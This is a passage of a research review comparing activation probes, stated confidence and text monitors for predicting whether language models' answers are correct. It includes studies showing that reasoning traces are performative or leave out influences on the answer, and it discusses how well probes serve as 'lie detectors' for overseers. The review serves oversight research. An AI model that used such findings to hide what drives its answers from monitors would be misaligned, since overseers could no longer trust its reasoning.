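The contrast between easy recall and hard problems is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. One easy question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed. Goodfire notes that "performative" is not meant to imply deception. Training rewards a correct final answer, so the model doesn't have to state its answer as soon as the probe can predict it.

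Boppana and colleagues show that the trace often doesn't state an answer that is already predictable. The gap between their probe and their monitor doesn't measure how well a good text reader could have predicted the answer, because they included the "N/A" option to discourage the monitor from solving the question itself. A reader allowed to solve it could probably have predicted many of the easy answers, since a capable model usually gets those right. The forced answers also revealed the early choice without using hidden states.

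A model's answer can also be predictable before the model has decided on it, just as one can predict that a student will solve an easy sum before the student has started. But the forced answers show that the model could usually give the same answer without the rest of the trace. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% probe confidence and using the probe's answer also cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the remaining reasoning did little to improve the answers.

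### What "wait" signals

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether words such as "wait" are performative. The monitor marked every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. The probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces. Those traces had 2.0 of these events per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others.

The researchers conclude that the moments are genuine signs of uncertainty and that they appear almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The first conclusion is reasonable for a trace as a whole, but "almost exclusively" is too strong for a little more than a twofold difference. Question difficulty may also explain the difference, since hard questions can cause both more hesitation and less predictable answers. Nyandwi and colleagues found that expressed doubt was mostly a sign of a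 hard question in the small model they studied.

A single "wait" doesn't show when the model changed its answer. The researchers looked for written reconsiderations in the ten steps after the probability of the leading option had changed by 20 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in these windows as in other ten-step windows, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed a lot with the window length and the size of the shift.

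### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-option questions. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sports were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

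Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This matches the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. An answer is harder to predict in advance when the model has to work it out in the text.

Cox and colleagues then took cases where the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they inserted misleading reasoning instead, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. An answer can thus be predictable from the start and not need the reasoning, yet still change if the reasoning points to a different answer. The trace therefore still matters after a probe's prediction of the final answer has settled.

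Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally large changes in perpendicular directions did. In one case, a model steered towards "yes" falsely wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave a wrong answer consistent with that claim. The researchers take such results as evidence that the model's early commitment causes its answer. But they steered the model at every token it wrote, not only before it began reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the answer, but not whether the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began.

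Forecasts show a similar pattern. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, a 32-billion-parameter model's average confidence on each question was very similar with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, reasoning made the correct answer the most likely one in only 4% of cases, and the same wrong answer remained the most likely in 72%.

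### Influence that the reasoning leaves out

Text and activations can also disagree about what influenced an answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, whose prompts include news articles. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In each comparison they measured three changes:

- the change in the stated probability, averaged over three forecasts
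- the change in the wording of the reasoning, beyond the usual variation between repeated runs
- the change in the score of a correctness probe

Removing the article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary repeated runs. Across all 1,303, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.22.

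The probe's score followed the stated probability more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.57, and moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the two still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a "lie detector".

That description is too strong. The stated probability is part of the text, so anyone who runs the prompt with and without the article can see that the article affected the forecast. The probe tracks this visible change, which the model's reasoning does not explain. The probe also needs both runs to show the article's influence, since its score on a single forecast does not indicate which article the model relied on.

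The two correlations are not directly comparable either, because the 0.22 covers only the removals, while the 0.57 also includes 489 cases in which the researchers added a false article. The measure of reasoning compares words and sequences of characters, so it can miss a change in one decisive phrase. Each average covers only three forecasts, so some of the changes above 0.05 may be due to chance. If so, the true share of hidden influence is lower than 23%.

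The model was much more open when the prompt included a false article. It followed the article and mentioned it on 81.2% of the questions, mentioned it but resisted it on 14.7%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Part of the difference between the two tests may be that the model can mention an added article but has nothing in the prompt to mention when one is removed.

### Both sure and wrong

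A wrong answer that neither readout flags is the most dangerous case for an overseer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but the same association can lead it to say that he was born there. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland.

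To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model from using the tokens that name the subject and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They labeled an error *associated*, meaning that it relied on something learned about the subject, if the change was larger than the average for right answers. They labeled all other errors *unassociated*. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

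The researchers then tested how well several readouts distinguished each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Readout | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Token probability could not detect associated errors at all, and the best probe was only moderately better. Page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, so much of the probes' success on those errors may come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects, and made up about 29% of wrong answers about the most-viewed ones.

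The same difference appeared when Llama-3-8B was trained to decline to answer on one kind of error and then tested on new cases of that kind. It declined in 82% of cases for unassociated errors but only 33% for associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, so "sure" here means that the model concentrated its probability on a few answers. Their results may also make activations look less informative than they are. The last-token probe used only the final layer, while other studies usually got their best results from earlier layers. The researchers also defined associated errors as wrong answers that rely on the subject about as strongly as right answers do, so the definition itself makes the hidden states somewhat similar. Even so, the probe would rank the wrong answer above the right one in almost a third of pairs. Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed most of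 the traces ruined by a single step, which may be a similar problem in mathematics.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for signals that distinguish confident mistakes from confident right answers. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They called an answer confident if the entropy over the four options was in the lowest quarter, and uncertain if it was in the highest.

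Features counted as uncertainty features if they were more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and as incorrectness features if they were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Some features met both conditions. The researchers then switched features off in Llama to see what effect they had.

| Type of feature | Number found | Effect of switching features off |
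|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | One feature alone lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Accuracy changed by 0.03 points on average |
| Both | 102 | Switching off 55 together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered entropy by 75% |

Switching off the mixed features made the model far more confident but only slightly more accurate, which is further evidence that confidence can change without a comparable change in correctness. The prediction results matter more to an overseer. The incorrectness features predicted correctness barely better than chance. The best-predicting features were three mixed features from one layer, which reached an AUROC of 0.787, while the entropy of the model's answer reached 0.805 without using hidden states.

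Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. However, their category of incorrectness features, which matters most for confident mistakes, is the least stable. Only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in the category when the researchers instead divided confident and uncertain answers at the median. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have qualified by chance.

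Even if individual features predict correctness weakly, a combination of them may predict it better. In *The Confidence Manifold*, each feature of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. A probe trained only on confident answers, half right and half wrong, would test more directly whether activations can reveal confident mistakes.

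## Which readout transfers better to new subjects?

A probe trained on one subject often ranks answers usefully in a related one, but its probabilities there can be badly wrong. Readouts that need no training, such as stated confidence, can't overfit to one subject, but they often rank answers worse to begin with. Researchers have tested trained text readers on new subjects much less often.

### Ranking, probability scale and direction

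A linear probe turns the score $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability. On a new subject, three things may or may not still work:

- the *ranking* of answers, which AUROC measures
- the *probability scale*, or calibration
- the *direction* $w$, which separated right from wrong answers in the old subject

The scale can fail while the ranking survives. Suppose the hidden states for the new subject all differ from the old ones by the same vector $c$. The score then becomes

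$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot c$$

Every score moves by the same amount, $w \cdot c$, so the answers stay in the same order but every probability changes. If $w \cdot c$ is 2, an answer that should get a probability of 0.50 gets 0.88. An overseer who checks the lowest-scoring answers first would still check them in the same order, but one who accepts every answer above 0.85 would accept many wrong ones.

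*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) had already reported limited transfer between datasets. Later studies help distinguish between the possible causes.

### From trivia to cities and arithmetic

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other kinds of question, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model answers. Its direction is the average hidden state for questions the model gets right minus the average for those it gets wrong.

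They compared it with two other readouts. One was a logistic regression trained on the same trivia labels, which used text embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The other was the model's stated confidence. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Embedding classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training subject) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
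| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The embedding classifier was slightly better on trivia, but the probe was better on four of the five new subjects. Some models were exceptions. On arithmetic, for example, the stated confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

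No readout worked well on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified about two-thirds of the answers correctly, so the hidden states contain a signal that the trivia direction misses. But the models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of these problems, presumably because they had to answer without writing out their working. The result is therefore weak evidence about mathematics when models write out their reasoning. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe, which read the hidden state after the reasoning, ranked answers to harder mathematics problems well.

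The choice of layer also affects transfer. For Llama 3.3, the best layer on trivia was 76 of 80. The trivia direction ranked arithmetic answers with an AUROC of 0.979 at layer 32, compared with 0.835 at layer 76, and GSM8K answers with 0.625, compared with 0.499. The researchers chose layer 32 using the test results, so its figures are somewhat too high, but they suggest that the best layer for one subject may be a poor choice for another.

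The probability scale transferred much worse than the ranking. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also turned the probe into a yes-or-no classifier, using a cut-off chosen on trivia. Right and wrong answers appear to count equally in the accuracies, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and new subject | AUROC of trivia probe | Accuracy with trivia cut-off | Accuracy of probe trained on the new subject |
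|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, cities | 0.840 | 0.500 | 0.774 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cities | 0.842 | 0.515 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.520 | 0.943 |
| Mistral 7B, cities | 0.880 | 0.771 | 0.811 |

An AUROC of 0.84 allows about 76% accuracy with the best cut-off if the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Ministral's probe therefore ranked the city answers well enough to be useful, but the trivia cut-off put nearly all of them on the same side. A small set of labelled answers from the new subject would be enough to choose a better cut-off.

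### Why the embedding classifier fell behind

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the probe transfers better because it picks up the model's own estimate of its competence, which isn't in the question's meaning. They think the embedding classifier relies on patterns that happen to occur with right answers in trivia.

Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation. When the researchers replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which can fit more complicated patterns, the embedding classifier's average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on the trivia questions it was trained on but fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on birth years.

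The second half is less certain, because the two classifiers differ in training method as well as input. A logistic regression on 3,072 numbers can fit accidental patterns much more easily than a difference between two averages can. Using a difference between averages for the embeddings too would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the hidden states.

A better text reader might also find the signal in the question. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral answered correctly, the highest-scoring were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Any reader who knows these people are famous could predict that a language model would get their birth years right. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states predicted its factual knowledge only slightly better than another model's did, so most of what transfers may be general information about how well known something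 is.

### What a below-chance score means

Good performance within a subject doesn't guarantee transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* reports results for probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested on three other sets covering science, common sense and fact-checking. The models read right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets instead of writing their own. Across eight models, the average AUROC on the three new sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

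Probes trained separately on each new dataset did much better, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.96 on the science questions and 0.79 to 0.95 on fact-checking. The hidden states therefore contained a readable signal for each dataset, but the TruthfulQA direction captured little of it.

Geometry explains how a score can fall below 0.5. Let $\delta$ be the average hidden state of right answers minus the average for wrong answers in the new dataset. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves with the same standard deviation $\tau$, then

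$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $w$ points partly the same way as $\delta$, right answers score higher on average and the AUROC is above 0.5. When the two are perpendicular, it is exactly 0.5. When $w$ points partly the opposite way, wrong answers score higher and the AUROC is below 0.5.

On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47. By the formula, an AUROC of 0.18 means that wrong answers scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than right ones. Reversing that probe would raise its AUROC to 0.82, but an overseer without labelled answers from the new subject wouldn't know to reverse it.

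A probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. The paper concludes that the signal is present but lies in a different direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because a probe perpendicular to the difference between right and wrong answers should score about 0.5, and the TruthfulQA probe scored 0.18 on HaluEval. The TruthfulQA direction must also respond to something that is more common in HaluEval's wrong answers, such as their style. An AUROC as high as 0.99 also suggests that HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in some superficial way.

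### Training on several subjects

One remedy is to train on several datasets at once, so that a feature that predicts correctness in only one of them gets less weight. *The Confidence Manifold* tests this by training on three datasets and testing on a fourth. These are the average AUROCs on the three sets other than TruthfulQA:

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets |
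|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

All five instruction-tuned models improved, to between 0.73 and 0.91, while the three GPT-2 models barely did. The GPT-2 models are also smaller, so the study can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of size.

The improvement may not come only from using more datasets. TruthfulQA is unusual because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions, and joint training adds ordinary question sets that probably resemble the test set more closely. Training a probe on one of those sets, with the same number of examples, would show how much variety adds.

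Asking the model can work even better on ordinary questions. Qwen2 7B's P(True), the probability it gives to an answer being true, needed no training and had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the same three sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) scored 0.48, while a simple classifier trained on the hidden states scored 0.93. A probe trained on misconceptions therefore does much better than P(True) on misconceptions, but it did worse when moved to ordinary questions.

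### New programming languages and new tasks

Code allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change the programming language and keep the same kind of problem. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs in Python, C++ and Java. Each model then judged its own programs with a single "yes" or "no". The researchers predicted whether a program would pass its tests from either the probability of "yes" or a probe on the hidden state at that point. They never tested on a problem used in training, even in a different language.

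| Model and readout | AUROC, same language | AUROC, new language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss, probability of "yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

The probability of "yes" needs no training and hardly changed. In a new language, the probe lost most of its lead for Qwen3-Coder and all of it for gpt-oss. The remaining lead for Qwen3-Coder, 0.035, was not statistically significant.

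The probe could go from outperforming the probability of "yes" to doing worse than it when the type of task changed. When the researchers trained Qwen3-Coder's probe on BigCodeBench, which consists of practical tasks that use software libraries, and tested it on the algorithmic puzzles of LiveCodeBench, its AUROC was 0.697, compared with 0.815 for the probability of "yes". When the probe was trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, the two methods were about equal for Qwen3-Coder, but the probe was worse for gpt-oss.

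The ability to recognise hard problems accounted for most of the transfer. In a new language, no method had a within-problem AUROC above 0.64 for predicting program correctness. A probe given only the problem, before Qwen3-Coder had written any code, reached an AUROC of 0.755 across problems in a new language, but only 0.531 within a problem.

Campos and colleagues also looked for a direction that transfers better by testing which parts of the hidden state the model uses to reach a verdict. They copied part of the hidden state from one program's judgment into another's and searched for the six dimensions that most reliably carried the verdict with them. They then trained a probe on those dimensions alone to predict the verdict, using only programs that the model had judged correctly. On other programs, they took the probe's confidence as a sign that the model's verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder,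 the AUROC of this score fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 in a new language, while that of an ordinary probe, trained directly on whether verdicts were right, fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Probes on six random dimensions did much worse, so having few dimensions doesn't explain the improvement.

The method didn't help with gpt-oss, and it didn't beat the best ordinary methods at predicting whether the program itself was correct. A direction can control a model's verdict without showing whether the verdict is right, as the steering experiments on stated confidence also suggest.

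A probe's AUROC falls less when the change of subject is smaller. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on BigCodeBench with one domain left out at a time, such as cryptography or networking, and tested them on that domain. Averaged over seven domains, AUROC changed by between −0.020 and +0.022 across four models. Training on LiveCodeBench and testing on the same version of BigCodeBench, or the reverse, lowered it by 0.036 to 0.127.

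These results probably overstate transfer slightly. Klassert reports the best of six probes for each test, and the AUROCs on BigCodeBench were only 0.64 to 0.73 even without a change of domain, so they had little room to fall. The contrast still makes sense, because a held-out domain brings new libraries but keeps the prompt format and the general type of task, while a new benchmark changes all three.

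### Differences between model families

A probe that transfers in one model may not transfer in another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. For each model, a probe was trained on each set and tested on the other two without further fitting. Transfer was measured by how much more accurate the probe was than always guessing the most common outcome.

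Llama 3.2 3B's probes beat this guess by 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and by 15.2 points on new datasets, so they kept about 81% of their advantage. Gemma 2 2B's probes had the largest advantage within a dataset, but on new datasets they did worse than the guess on average. Qwen3-1.7B's probes had little advantage within a dataset and none on new ones.

The paper suggests that Llama transfers better because its training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways. Llama also declined 62.9% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 1.7% for Qwen, and refusals counted as not correct for the probes. Part of what transferred may therefore be a signal that Llama is about to decline. Most of its advantage within a dataset remained when the study removed refusals, but that test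 doesn't show how much of the transfer would remain.

Gemma's direction may also transfer better than its poor result suggests. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, and the share of right answers differs between datasets. A probe could rank Gemma's answers fairly well and still do worse than the guess because its scores had shifted, as happened with Ministral's answers about cities. AUROCs for the same transfers would distinguish poor ranking from shifted scores.

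### Text readers on unfamiliar reasoning

The broadest direct comparison of probes and text readers on unfamiliar data comes from Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who published nine tasks in 2026 for testing methods that analyse reasoning traces. None of the tasks is to predict correctness. They compared three kinds of probe, a classifier based on TF-IDF word frequencies, and GPT-5.2 as a reader, prompted with or without a few examples.

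On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best prompted reader. The largest gap was in predicting whether a model was about to stop reasoning. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, mainly because it nearly always predicted that the model would stop.

Three of the tasks concern uncertainty, and no method transferred well on any of them:

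- *Stated confidence.* Given a reasoning trace, the method predicts whether it will make the model report higher or lower confidence than usual. Training used ethical dilemmas and the test used math puzzles. All methods were close to chance on the puzzles.
- *Unusual answers.* The method predicts whether a trace leads to the model's usual answer or a rarer one. Most methods barely beat chance on new questions. The word-frequency classifier kept 98% of its score, but that score was at chance from the start.
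- *Answer entropy.* The method predicts how undecided the model is partway through a trace, measured by making it answer immediately. On familiar questions, an attention probe explained 42% of the variance, compared with 25% for the best prompted reader. On unfamiliar ones, every method did worse than predicting the average.

The failure on answer entropy may come from the probability scale. The researchers measured success by $R^2$, which compares a method's squared errors with the variance of the true values:

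$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance}}$$

$R^2$ can be negative even when the predictions rank the traces perfectly. If the true entropies have a variance of 0.01 and every prediction is 0.2 too high, the mean squared error is 0.04 and $R^2$ is −3. Such an offset is a realistic risk here because average entropy ranged from about 0.03 on one unfamiliar dataset to 0.45 on another. Ivanova and colleagues also suspect a problem of scale and suggest predicting relative confidence instead. A rank correlation would show whether the methods still ordered the traces correctly.

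A simple measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning could also be used to detect whether a user's opinion had swayed it, although that task was not meant to measure uncertainty. The measure had an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data and did about as well as the best methods. A detector of undue influence may therefore work on a new subject only because models are easier to sway when they are unsure.

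These comparisons favour the probes in one important respect, because the probes and the word-frequency classifier learned from many labelled traces, while GPT-5.2 had at most a handful of examples. Ivanova and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model on the same traces. None of these studies shows which readout transfers better, because none trains both a correctness probe and a capable reader of the full reasoning on one subject and then tests both on another.

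## What changes with larger models and longer reasoning?

Larger models state better-calibrated confidence, mainly because they get more answers right. Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from activations recorded before the reasoning starts. Studies often vary model size and reasoning length together, for example by comparing a small chat model with a large reasoning model. The most informative studies vary only one of the two.

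### Stated confidence in larger models

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with just a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, so reasoning length played no part. The questions came from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

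| Parameters | Right, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Right, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

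Calibration improves because accuracy rises towards a stated confidence that hardly changes. A model that always states a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of 0.6 when it gets 30% of its answers right and 0 when it gets 90% right. It stops being well calibrated when the questions get harder, as Qwen3-14B did between MATH-500 and SimpleQA in Xi and colleagues' study.

The fixed confidence level also limits one common correction. *Temperature scaling* replaces a confidence $c$ with

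$$\hat{c} = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

and chooses $T$ to reduce the ECE. A larger $T$ moves 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the method can't correct a model that always states more than 0.5 and is right less than half the time. For the smallest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, it left an ECE of 0.283. Adding a constant inside the brackets, which is called Platt scaling, reduced this to 0.060.

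Frontier models can also state nearly the same confidence every time. On the age-matching task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88.0 with a standard deviation of 5.2. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.119 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. This is one unusual task on which several models were close to guessing, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

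*BAS* (2026) reports that larger models generally have more reliable confidence. Two of its measures are ECE and the error rate among accepted answers, averaged as a system accepts more of them. A more accurate model does better on the second measure even if it ranks its answers at random, so this result fits Shen's explanation. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests how confidence responds to changes in wording, finds that results improve only mildly with size and that the improvement varies between models and methods.

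### Do larger models rank their answers better?

Shen's AUROCs rise with size within the Qwen family, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured each model's confidence from token probability, the number the model stated, and the hedging in its answer as judged by another model. Across models, calibration and discrimination were only weakly related, and for hedging they were nearly unrelated, so a low ECE is only weak evidence that a model's confidence can distinguish its wrong answers from its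 right ones.

Within the Qwen3 family, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did better on both measures than the smallest ones, whose scores were often close to random. The gains levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive. For hedging, the AUROC trend partly reversed, and small models appeared to do better. Tao and colleagues traced this to small models that ignored the instructions. The judge rated such answers as uncertain, and many were wrong, so the score reflected failures to follow instructions.

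*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found no consistent advantage for larger models. It compared five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1, on three sets of questions. It measured confidence from token probabilities, mostly the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer, rather than from a confidence the model writes. With the best of nine methods for each model, Ministral had an AUROC of 0.719 on MMLU, compared with 0.622 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 answered the questions far more accurately. On TruthfulQA the order reversed, with 0.618 for Ministral and 0.708 for GPT-4.1.

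This is consistent with Shen's finding that small models' stated confidence is close to useless. A small model nearly always states a high number, whereas a probability can take any value and so can preserve differences that the stated number loses. The sizes are also hard to compare directly, because each of the five models comes from a different family or generation and has its own set of wrong answers. A more accurate model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

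Training can matter more than size for how well a model judges its own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked five small models whether their own answers were true and used the probability they gave to "true" as their confidence. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.886 on ARC-Challenge and 0.667 on TruthfulQA. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 0.494 on TruthfulQA, no better than chance. Phalod took the verdict from the next token, so a model trained to reason first couldn't do so. The result shows that reasoning training alone doesn't guarantee a good immediate judgement, but it doesn't test longer reasoning.

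*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tests whether stated confidence follows an "internal" signal in 30 models on ten tasks. That signal is the probability of the chosen option on eight tasks and semantic entropy on the other two, so the study doesn't use hidden states. On the eight tasks with options, the correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal averaged only 0.135. The correlation rose with size in base models, which have learned only to continue text, but stayed flat or fell in models trained to follow instructions.

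The correlation probably falls because large instruction-tuned models often give one option almost all the probability. That leaves little variation in one of the two signals, so the correlation has to be weak. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that larger models have uncertainty they don't express.

### Probes on larger models

The clearest evidence that probes improve with size comes from statements that people supplied. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". They used up to a million labels and seven Qwen2.5 models. With $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, the probe's error followed

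$$1 - \text{AUROC} \approx 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

In one model family, each doubling of model size multiplied the probes' error by about 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. Getting halfway from chance to the lowest achievable error took about 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. Other families followed the same kind of curve, though the factor per doubling ranged from 0.76 to 0.93.

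This may not carry over to a model's own answers. A larger model has learned more facts, so it can recognise more of the false statements written by others. But its own wrong answers come disproportionately from the facts it still has wrong. If it has wrongly learned that Darnell was a Marine, it will write that, and a probe will probably score the statement as true.

*The Confidence Manifold* also uses supplied answers. Its probes on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 for the three GPT-2 models and 0.91 to 0.97 for eight newer models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The best result came from a model with 3 billion parameters, so the improvement may reflect better training as much as size.

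Probes do not clearly get better at predicting a model's own success as the model gets larger. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before the answer in two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for single answers but rose from 0.76 to 0.80 for the most common of five answers. Wu and Wei's formula would predict a 29% drop in error between these sizes. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports a better Brier score for a probe on Qwen3-14B (0.121) than on Qwen3-1.7B (0.157), but a Brier score can improve just because the model is right more often.

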